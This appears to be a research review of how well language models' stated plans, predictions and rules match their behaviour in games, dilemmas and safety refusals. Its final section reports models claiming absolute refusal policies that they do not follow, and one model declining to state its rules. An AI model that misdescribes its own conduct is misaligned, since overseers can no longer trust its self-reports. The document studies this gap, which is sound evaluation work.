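Rank correlation is useful when a model's stated numbers are on the wrong scale. The experimenter orders several situations by predicted rate and by measured rate, then correlates the two orders. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other. But if a model claims to return 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three games and actually returns 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though the claims are 37 points too high on average. Blandfort and Pawar therefore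 also report the average error, signed and absolute. They set the correlation to zero when a model predicts the same rate for every situation, because such predictions don't order the situations.

If measured rates are partly chance, even a perfect predictor will also correlate with them at less than 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this ceiling by simulating new data and divide each observed correlation by it. Without this step, a low correlation could mean either that the prediction is bad or that there is nothing stable to predict.

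Another way to estimate the ceiling is to split the runs at random into two halves and correlate them. Each half has only half the data, so *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) corrects the result *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If the halves correlate at 0.6, the corrected reliability is 0.75. This is the share of variance that a predictor could explain, so the highest possible correlation is its square root, about 0.87. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) mentions the common mistake of treating the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation. An observed correlation of 0.5 is 58% of the 0.87 ceiling. If the stated rates are equally noisy, the ceiling falls to 0.75, and the same correlation is 67% of it.

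### Errors over several steps

A model that follows its rule 95% of the time at each step will often break it somewhere in a long interaction. If the errors are independent, the probability of keeping the rule through ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and through twenty steps it is about 36%. To have a 95% chance of keeping the rule through ten steps, the model would have to follow it about 99.5% of the time at each step.

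Suppose a model writes a plan for ten rounds in a single answer, and the plan follows the model's rule throughout in 95% of runs. In live play, the model follows the rule at 95% of steps but in only 60% of complete games. The drop from 95% to 60% is a problem for a user who needs the rule kept throughout. But it doesn't necessarily mean the model is less inclined to follow the rule at any given step, because live play gives it ten chances to break the rule instead of one. An experimenter who compares whole plans with single steps will miss this gap. Comparing whole plans with whole games reveals it, but the experimenter may then mistake the effect of the extra chances for a weaker inclination to follow the rule.

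Errors are unlikely to be independent, since the model reads its own earlier moves. Suppose a model follows the rule at 95% of steps across many ten-step games. If it breaks the rule at every step in 5% of games and never in the others, 95% of games are error-free. If no game contains more than one error, only 50% are. The experimenter should therefore count error-free games directly, and record when the first error happens because it can change what later rounds test. In a repeated trust game, for example, an unforgiving partner stops sending after one betrayal.

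### Neutral answers

The answer options can change the result more than the metric. *Mind the Gap* tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers measured stated preferences by showing each model pairs of values and asking which should take priority, using five differently worded templates. They measured revealed preferences by giving each model 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. The researchers turned these wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The metric was the rank correlation between the stated and revealed orders.

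When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two sets of answers varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Allowing "equal" or "depends" for the abstract questions alone, and ranking only the decisive answers, raised that model's correlation to about 0.7. Also allowing neutral answers to the dilemmas removed the gain for many models.

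The score of 0.7 covers at most about half of the abstract comparisons, because it leaves out neutral answers and every model gave those at least 48.2% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, the models stated no priority that their choices could match or contradict, so 0.7 can't be taken as the true figure for all of them. Versions of Mistral's 8B model answered almost every dilemma neutrally, which left too few choices to build a ranking, so the figures near zero don't show that the models contradicted themselves.

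The apparent link between capability and consistency also depended on the answer options. Among 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models were no more consistent when both parts of the test forced a choice (rank correlation −0.2, p = 0.47). They were more consistent when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (0.58, p = 0.02), but not when both parts allowed them (−0.04).

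The researchers then tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and telling it to follow the higher-ranked value in every conflict. Ministral 3B, Gemma 3 4B and a few others improved modestly, but many models got worse, including all those in the Claude family. *Mind the Gap* concludes that giving a model a list of values often isn't enough to override its existing habits.

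That is plausible, but the metric could also miss some cases where the model did follow the instruction. Several values can support the same action, so a low-ranked value wins whenever it is on the same side as a high-ranked one. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might have an Elo ranking that differs from its list.

### When asking changes the behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied what happens when a self-report and the behaviour share a conversation. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1, on four tasks:

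- a card game in which the model decides how many cards to turn over, and turning over more is riskier;
- a sycophancy test in which it answers a moral dilemma, reads an opposing opinion and answers again;
- an honesty test in which it states its confidence in a factual answer and then reviews it;
- a test of implicit bias, which measures how strongly it associates social groups with stereotypes.

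The model also filled in a questionnaire about a policy for the task, such as turning over cards carefully. Each task had two contrasting policies, and the researchers repeated each policy under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. They ran everything once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and once in separate conversations.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
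|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

All the figures are correlations, and a negative one means that stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more biased answers. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

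The sycophancy result did not hold because the models' behaviour changed between the two set-ups. Their questionnaire answers were similar in both, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one didn't predict their behaviour in the other. After a questionnaire about relying on their own judgement, the models never gave way to the opposing opinion. They gave way 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. An auditor who asked about independence and then ran the test in the same conversation would therefore have found the models' behaviour consistent with their answers, and missed how often they gave way without the questionnaire.

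The 0.47 is also weaker evidence about individual reports than it seems, because it comes mostly from the contrast between the two questionnaires. When Kocielnik and colleagues matched runs across the questionnaires, how far a report shifted did not predict how far the behaviour shifted (−0.02).

Filling in a questionnaire can change a model's behaviour even if the questionnaire doesn't mention the task. Kocielnik and colleagues also used a standard personality questionnaire about broad traits such as agreeableness, and its scores barely predicted behaviour. But models that had just filled it in gave way 17% of the time, compared with 55% without it, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards, compared with 8.9. Implicit bias barely changed. The study had no control using unrelated text of the same length, so part of the shift may come from having any earlier exchange in the conversation.

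Experiments on models' internal states make that more likely. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, for states such as happiness and focus in eight small open models. Asking a model to rate its state shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply shifted it just as much. Where ratings tracked the probe at all, the reading after the rating question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, and the reading before it explained 2.0%.

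### Controls

The separate conversations for the rule, advance and live questions should use the same temperature and reasoning setting. Testing whether a report is about this particular model also requires asking the same question about AI agents in general.

The order of the options can also distort the measured gap. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when it restated its view freely, and 23.3 points towards the last-listed one when it answered yes or no. Suppose a model would return 75% of the time without any order bias, but leans 15 points towards the first option. If the advance question offers "return or keep" and the live question offers "keep or return", the measured rates will be 90% and 60%, and the whole gap in the trust game example will be an artefact. According to *GYROval* (2026), telling a model that the order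 is random doesn't remove the bias, and varying the order is the only workable remedy for models reached through a company's servers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes presenting both orders as standard practice. Shuffling may not remove the whole effect in step-by-step play. In a card-choosing game in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), it reduced the bias, but the presentation of the options still influenced choices.

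Rewording a prompt can change a model's results far more than repeating it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test–retest reliability, measured by repeating the same prompt, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by rewording it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both on 150 tasks that require a model to call a software tool. At a temperature of zero, ten reruns changed the result on only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks for two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Small changes that kept the meaning, such as adding a generic instruction to use the tools, produced 11 to 58 times as much variation. Average accuracy hardly moved, because the rewording mostly changed which tasks the model got right. Repeating the same prompt at temperature zero would therefore greatly underestimate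 the noise in comparing a question asked in advance with one asked live, because their wording always differs a little.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six paraphrases but treats the six as one unit in the statistics, not as independent evidence, because answers to the same question tend to be correlated.

Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where the difference should be zero, before comparing different models. If a consistency test finds a gap between a model and itself, something is wrong with the test. When a test finds no gap, Kaplan's method requires reporting how large a gap the test could have missed. In a trust game with a return rate of about 75% in both presentations, an experiment with 20 runs per question can't rule out a gap of about 27 percentage points in either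 direction. With 150 runs per question, the gap it can't rule out falls to about 10 points.

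## Do models choose the same way when the interaction is presented in steps?

Searches of recent preprints found no study in which a language model plays the same multi-step game both by committing to a complete plan in advance and by choosing move by move. Such a study may exist, but for now the question has no direct answer. Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with people, using the centipede game. It would be easier to run with models because they can start every game in a fresh session.

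The closest experiments either test only one format, one-shot or step-by-step, or change something else along with the format. Some are relevant to step-by-step presentation, while others change only the wording or story of a fixed game and provide a baseline for the rest.

### Strategies written as programs

The closest match for a player with a single move is *PyGAAMAS*, a 2025 software project that runs language models through small economic games. Its developers asked each model to make a choice and, separately, to write its strategy as a Python program. The program is a complete advance plan because it must return an answer for every situation the game can produce. The eight models are all old now, and include GPT-4.5, Llama 3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3.

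Some models contradicted their own programs when they had to accept or reject a split in the ultimatum game. When the proposer offered $40 out of $100, Llama 3 and Qwen3 typically accepted, although the programs they wrote reject every offer below $50. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3 also accepted, consistent with their programs, which accept offers of at least $20 and $30 respectively. Mistral Small typically rejected the $40, while its program accepts or rejects such an offer at random.

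In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say. GPT-4.5 kept a median of $50 when it chose and about $70 in its program. Llama 3.3 kept $60 when it chose and $50 in its program, so a model's program can keep either more or less than the model does when it chooses.

Models followed instructions better when they wrote a program to make the choice than when they chose directly. *PyGAAMAS* gave each model a goal, such as the highest total income, and four possible splits: $500 and $100, $100 and $500, $400 and $300, or $325 each. The split of $400 and $300 has the highest total. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3 chose it in 50%, 43% and 40% of runs, but the programs they wrote always chose it. A program calculates the totals when it runs, whereas a model choosing directly has to add them up itself, and *PyGAAMAS* lists arithmetic mistakes as one cause of the wrong choices.

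Programs did worse in a game where one option pays more than the other whatever the opponent does. Llama 3.3 always chose the better option, but when it had to work out the payoffs from a description, its program was right only half the time. The developers swapped the names of the options in half of the runs, so a program that always returned the same name would be right exactly half the time. Qwen3 chose correctly in 50% to 100% of runs, depending on how much help the prompt gave, but its program never chose correctly.

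All the program scores in these tests are 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that each rests on very few programs. A request for code also invites a general rule and a calculation, unlike a request for a choice. The gaps show that a model's plan and its choice can disagree even over a single move, but part of the disagreement may come from writing the plan in a programming language. Asking for the same plan in ordinary words would show how much of it does.

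### Choices at points the experimenter describes

In a longer game, an experimenter can write the earlier moves into the prompt and ask only for the next one. The prompt then looks like one from a game in progress, but the model never made the moves attributed to it.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used such invented histories in a centipede game with six moves. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass, and a player who takes gets three quarters of it. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in one version of the game and half of the final pot in the other. The eight models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each model a separate prompt for each move. At the third move, for example, they told the model in the prompt that it was Player A, that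 it had passed at the first move and that Player B had passed at the second. They turned off the models' reasoning before answering and read the chance of taking from the probabilities for the first token.

The study's two "prompt types" differ in the role they give the model, not in how they present the game. One asks the model to choose as a participant in an experiment, and the other asks it to predict, as an expert, what a participant would choose. Each model's choices differed little between the two prompts, but the models differed widely from one another. GPT-5.4 took with near certainty from the third point on, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal final split. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B failed a test of the rules more than three-quarters of the time, so their choices may have little to do with the game.

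Saponara and colleagues then calculated where a complete game would end. For instance, the chance that it ends at the third point is the chance of passing at the first, times the chance of passing at the second, times the chance of taking at the third. This calculation is correct only if a model chooses the same way after playing the earlier moves as it does after reading about them, and the study had no live games to check that. Some of the invented histories also contain moves that the model would not make. For example, GPT-5.4 takes at the third point, but its prompt for the fifth point includes a history in which it passed there.

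In the study's main experiment, the prompt listed six invented past choices in which the model had supposedly divided points between itself and another participant. The more generous these choices were, the less likely the models were to take at almost every step. But the prompt also instructed the model to act in line with the list, so the effect may come from that instruction rather than the history.

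*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a strategy with live play. The researchers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the two options. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Separate prompts asked for a choice in the opening round and after each possible result of the previous round, and each prompt was repeated 50 times. The researchers inferred a strategy from the answers rather than asking the model to state one.

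The table gives the number of times out of 50 that each model cooperated. "Exploited" means that one player cooperated and the other defected.

| Model | Opening round | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
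| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 |

After mutual defection, the answers ranged from Claude, which always returned to cooperation, to GPT-4o, which never did.

The five models then played ten-round games live, each against every model including a copy of itself, and were reminded of all earlier rounds before each choice. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. This matches their separate answers, in which all five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. It is a weak test, though, because no model ever defected, and the models hardly differ when both players have cooperated. It remains unknown whether GPT-4o would really never forgive a partner in live play.

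The live games are a weak check even on the opening move. Gemini opened with cooperation in 41 of 50 separate answers and in all its live games. If each pair of models played once, Gemini made six opening moves, and a model that cooperates 82% of the time would cooperate in all six about 30% of the time. A scripted opponent would be a much better test. If a program cooperated for two rounds and defected in the third, it would exploit any model that had cooperated until then, and the researchers could compare that model's next move with its 50 separate answers.

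In another set of games, where the prompt gave the exact number of rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round every time, while the other four models still cooperated. GPT-5's defection doesn't contradict the answers it gave separately, because those answers were about a different game, one lasting "several rounds" with no exact number given.

The amount of history in the prompt also affects the model's choices. When Pal and colleagues described only the last round, Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When they described the last two rounds, it defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before. A strategy inferred from one-round questions can therefore give wrong predictions for a live game, where the model sees the full history. This particular error wouldn't show up in a live game, because Claude always defects right after being exploited,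 so mutual cooperation can't come next.

### Behaviour over many steps

If a model followed a rule with a small, constant chance of error at each step, its first errors would become gradually rarer over a long game because fewer games would still be error-free. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured when models give up in 84,540 runs of a game based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could have one treat at once or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim one marshmallow and end the game, or wait. Waiting to the end earned two. The eight models were older ones, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.1 8B.

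Models claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6% (the paper gives 17.6%). They claimed at the first step in 6.2% of runs. Over the other 19 steps, the chance of claiming averaged about 0.6% per step, a tenth as much. The error rate was therefore far from constant, although the reward for waiting never changed.

The pattern also depended on the model. GPT-4o mini claimed in about 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite claimed in more than 4,500, or about 43% of its runs if the runs were divided equally among the models. Gemini and DeepSeek 3.1 mostly claimed at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second group of claims late in the game. Asking a model once at the start might identify one that claims immediately, but would probably miss one that waits until step 17 to claim.

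That last point is a guess, because Bogdanov and colleagues never asked the models in advance how long they would wait. Their study shows how behaviour changes along a sequence, but not whether it departs from a plan. Many of the claims also followed from the role in the prompt. Three quarters of the runs gave the model an age, and the odds of claiming at any given step were 8.65 times higher for models playing a child than for those playing an adult. A model that claimed the marshmallow as a child may therefore have been portraying its assigned role accurately.

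Making the models stop and question themselves before each choice barely changed the result. It raised the odds of claiming by 10%.

Experiments that compare a single trust game with a repeated one do not test presentation, because the two are different games. A change in a model's choices between them is therefore not an inconsistency in itself. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, queried ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their websites between November 2023 and January 2024. In the single game, all three sent about half of their 12 points and returned between 23% and 32% of what they could return. In the first of six rounds with the same partner, Claude sent over 60% and the other two still sent about half. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, while Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%.

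The six rounds probably weren't separate steps either, because the model apparently wrote them all out itself. Each model played both sides, and one request covered five complete games.

One result is still hard to explain by the difference between the games. When the prompt told Claude to play selfishly, it sent 20% of its points in the single game, 66% in the first of six rounds, and 18% in a version where a die roll could end the game after any round. A selfish sender who reasons backwards from the last possible round should send nothing in any of these games. The two longer games also seem too similar to justify a drop from 66% to 18%, since the first lasts six rounds and the second lasts about four on average.

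### What the model has read before it chooses

A one-shot description usually gives a player the odds, while a player in a live game often has to infer them from what has happened so far. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested whether this difference alone changes choices. Twenty models chose between two gambles. The prompt either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The study used three basic pairs of gambles and asked each version of a question ten times.

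Ge and colleagues compared the models with an ideal player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. Among the models from leading companies, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, stayed close to this ideal in both presentations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, moved somewhat further from it when given the list of payoffs. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat moved much further from it, as did nearly all the open models, including those trained to reason, although the larger open models shifted less.

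Some of that movement may be sensible, since a record gives only an estimate of the odds. If a gamble pays out 70% of the time, the share of wins in a record of 20 payoffs typically misses that figure by about 10 percentage points, and in a record of 100 by about 5. Even a careful player will sometimes choose differently after a misleading record. Many models did come closer to the ideal with 100 payoffs than with 20, as we would expect if this uncertainty affected their choices. But a large gap between reasoning and conversational models remains, even though both faced the same uncertainty.

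The model sees the list of payoffs in a single prompt and makes one choice. The experiment therefore tests one part of step-by-step interaction, learning from outcomes, but not acting in steps. Learning from outcomes seems to make only a modest difference for the strongest reasoning models.

Live play also fills the context with earlier questions and answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) measured the effect of this build-up on medical decisions. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one has a history of harmful behaviour, such as heavy drinking. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide randomly. The study tested 19 configurations of 12 models, with seven models run both with and without extended reasoning. In the main experiment, where each model worked through many scenarios in one conversation,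 the models chose the random option 83% of the time, compared with 64% when each question came alone in a fresh session.

Hosseini and colleagues regard their main finding as unaffected, since random allocation was the most common choice in both formats. But a 19-point shift is large for anyone checking consistency, and it is unlikely to be sampling noise, because individual models mostly repeated the same answer when asked again. Ratings of the patients' responsibility also shifted, with an average absolute difference between formats of 0.44 points on a five-point scale in one set of scenarios and 0.56 on a seven-point scale in the other.

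The turns of the conversation weren't steps of one interaction, because a decision about one patient changed nothing in the next scenario. The random-allocation question came first among the five questions about each scenario, so any earlier answers that influenced it were about other patients. The experiment shows that irrelevant earlier turns can move a choice by about 19 points. In a live game the earlier turns are relevant, and how much they would add is unknown.

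### How far wording and story move a model

A difference between one-shot and stepwise behaviour means little unless it is larger than the difference that rewording alone can produce. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewording in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same model. It kept the payoffs fixed and varied the format of each player's role description, the story around the game, and the format of the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, with 30 games per version.

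| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the role description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story around the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain description of its role and 23.0% of the time when given a more descriptive version. Ye and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, but if the descriptive one hinted at rivalry, part of the drop would reflect a change in content. The drop is also the largest of several comparisons, so it somewhat overestimates the effect.

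The last row is the most relevant to steps because it concerns how a player reads the record of its own past. That record was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant, and it was small. This is mildly reassuring for studies that describe earlier moves in the prompt, although both formats were text in a prompt, not real conversations.

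The steps did magnify the effect of wording. Switching GPT-5.2 from the plain to the descriptive role changed its cooperation by 27.1 points on average against four simple programs, and by 75.2 points against a copy of itself. Two copies react to each other, so one early defection can lead to many more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to wording against their copies than against the programs, while DeepSeek V3.2 was less sensitive. A test against a fixed opponent can therefore understate how much wording matters between two models.

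The story had larger effects in older models, but the evidence is weaker. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) takes its cooperation rates from the charts of an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari rather than from new model runs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs in both stories, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting between chief executives, but cooperated 98.7% of the time when it was a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate rose from 8.7% to 32.3%. The figures are approximate, but a reading error couldn't produce GPT-4's gap of nearly 99 points.

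Stories also change behaviour in tasks without an opponent. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigations with the same stages and kinds of action, and presented them as a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Across 1,890 sessions with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, the models talked to people most in the medical story, read documents most in the computer story and ran tests most in the crime story. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the personality assigned in the prompt. The number of documents and characters varied slightly between the stories, but probably not enough to affect the results. Extra talking in the medical story and extra testing in the crime story went with lower success in two of the three models, so these habits don't seem to be useful adaptations.

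Some changes to a prompt's wording also change the model's goal. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prisoner's dilemma prompts. "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate in every situation, and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost always. A model that responds to these sentences is following instructions. "Play like a pro" names no goal, yet it made Claude Sonnet 4 stop returning to cooperation after exploiting the other player, and Llama 3.3 70B stop forgiving defections. The other three models changed little.

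Rewording doesn't always have large effects. Hosseini and colleagues changed the label of the random option for five of their models, which chose it 79.3% of the time when it was called "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin". This spread of about 6 points is about a third of the 19-point difference between one long conversation and separate sessions. Ge and colleagues found that reversing the order of the gambles, or presenting them as losses instead of gains, hardly affected the reasoning models from leading companies but strongly affected the conversational ones. In the study by Saponara and colleagues, GPT-5.4 divided points selfishly when asked for its own choice and generously when asked to predict a participant's, but its choices in the centipede game changed little between the two prompts.

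A direct test of whether steps change a model's choices would therefore need several wordings of both the advance question and the live question for each model, with the same role and story throughout. Suppose a model cooperates 20 points less often when it plays live. If two wordings of the live question also differ by 20 points, as two stories did for GPT-5.2, the steps may not have caused the gap. If the wordings differ by only 3 points, as the stories did for Claude Haiku 4.5, the steps are the more likely cause.

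## Do models follow the rules they say they follow?

Models often act against rules they have stated. One study found this in about 3% of runs and another in about three quarters of prompts, and much of the difference comes from how researchers obtained and tested the rules. A stated rule can be as broad as a theory of rational choice or as narrow as a promise to another player about the next move. Most of the rules tested so far fall between these.

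### Predicting a character's play in the trust game

Mannekote and colleagues had Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 2 27B play the first player in the full trust game. Each model played as 50 invented people, described by traits such as age, education, political views and openness. The researchers also asked each model in three ways how a trait would affect the amount sent. They asked it to rank the levels of the trait (the age groups, for example) by how much such people trust others, once without mentioning the game and once after explaining it. They also asked how many dollars people at each level would send.

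They measured agreement by the rank correlation between the predicted order of a trait's levels and the order in the model's own play. Because a rank correlation ignores the size of an effect, they also calculated an effect-size difference, which is the difference between the predicted and actual share of variation in amounts sent that the trait explains. The table gives the median rank correlation over nine traits, with the median effect-size difference in percentage points in brackets.

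| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ranking, game not mentioned | 0.80 (2) | 0.49 (1) | 0.80 (9) |
| Trust ranking, game explained | 0.40 (6) | 0.50 (1) | 0.40 (9) |
| Dollar estimates, game explained | 0.83 (10) | 0.50 (3) | 0.00 (21) |

Explaining the game did not improve the rankings. When the models estimated dollar amounts, they greatly exaggerated the influence of some traits. For openness, the predicted share of variation was 54 to 56 points too high for all three models. The correlations are coarse, though, because a trait with two levels, such as citizenship, can only score 1 or −1, and a random guess about a trait with three levels has a one in six chance of a perfect score.

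The researchers then put a ranking into the prompt before the model played. When the ranking was the model's own earlier one, agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 8B, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. They also supplied altered rankings to see whether a researcher could impose a belief. With a mildly altered ranking (correlated at 0.80 with the original), agreement between play and the supplied ranking was only 0.30 for Llama 70B, −0.14 for Llama 8B and 0.08 for Gemma. With a heavily altered ranking, it was 0.20, 0.40 and 0.14 respectively. Llama 8B matched its own ranking perfectly but not a mildly altered one, so it was not simply following whatever the prompt contained. The test used only 50 characters, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

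In a longer version, the models forecast what a character would send in each of six rounds against a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. The forecasts generally got worse for later rounds, except for Llama 8B's. Its errors stayed flat or fell slightly against the partners who returned $3 or $5.

These predictions are about how the model will play a character, not rules it states about itself. If the model acts less generously when playing a pensioner than it predicted, its prediction was wrong, but it hasn't broken a policy.

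### Rules that call for chance

In some games, the best rule is to choose at random. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, on one such game. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and the column player does better when they don't. The row player's prize for matching on Top and Left is *k* times a base prize, and every other prize is one or two times the base.

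In equilibrium, each player mixes their two options in proportions that make the other player's options equally good on average. If the column player chooses Left with probability *q*, the row player earns an average of *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom, which are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. The column player's prizes don't depend on *k*, so the row player should choose Top half the time however large *k* is. When *k* was 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies, much as people do.

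Many of the models worked out the equilibrium mix but then gave a reason for choosing one option. Foster read a random sample of replies and found this in all 48 from Gemma, Qwen3.8 27B and Haiku as column player. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. In a single round, this doesn't lower the model's expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because both options then earn the same. Over many sessions, though, an opponent can learn the pattern and profit from it.

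Part of the problem is that models struggle to choose at random with set probabilities. When Foster told the models to pick one letter with a given probability, Haiku and Gemini always picked the more likely letter if the probabilities were unequal, and Luna did so in 954 of 960 replies. Giving the models a tool that returned a random number cut the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Showing them their earlier choices did not help in the same way. Five of the six switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions when told to choose evenly, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. A model that says it returns money four times out of five may therefore be unable to do so without a source of random numbers.

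### Safety rules in a model's own words

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) most directly tests whether models follow the rules they state for themselves. Its Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit examines GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and o4-mini in three stages, across 45 categories of potentially harmful request, from sexual violence to risky financial advice.

1. In a fresh conversation, the audit asks the model five questions about its policy for one category: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would put the policy in one sentence. A judge model then classifies the rule. An absolute rule refuses everything in the category. A conditional rule refuses unless a named condition holds, such as an educational purpose. An adaptive rule has conditions and also depends on framing, such as a request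 being for fiction. If the answers are too vague to test, the judge labels the rule opaque and the audit leaves that category out of the score.
2. In separate conversations that contain nothing from the first stage, the model answers test prompts. A list of refusal phrases sorts the answers into refusals and compliance, and the judge model decides unclear cases.
3. A fixed procedure works out what each rule predicts for each prompt and counts how often the model did that. A score of 1 means it always did.

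The prompts came from three existing collections, and the four models' answers produced 47,496 observations. The table shows each score, followed in brackets by the number of categories it is based on.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | All rules | Opaque categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.324 (9) | 0.317 (4) | 0.636 (32) | 0.545 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.264 (34) | 0.119 (4) | 0.543 (7) | 0.294 | 0 |
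| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.214 (36) | 0.180 (5) | 0.611 (4) | 0.245 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.777 (20) | 0.784 (9) | 1.000 (3) | 0.800 | 13 |

DeepSeek and Llama claimed to refuse all requests in more than 70% of categories, but in most of those categories they did not. The four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. The reasoning model, o4-mini, followed its stated rules most consistently but often wouldn't describe them. When asked about its rule on hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. A second judge, GPT-4o, found 13 of o4-mini's 20 supposedly absolute rules too vague to test. Counting these as opaque would roughly double o4-mini's number of opaque categories.

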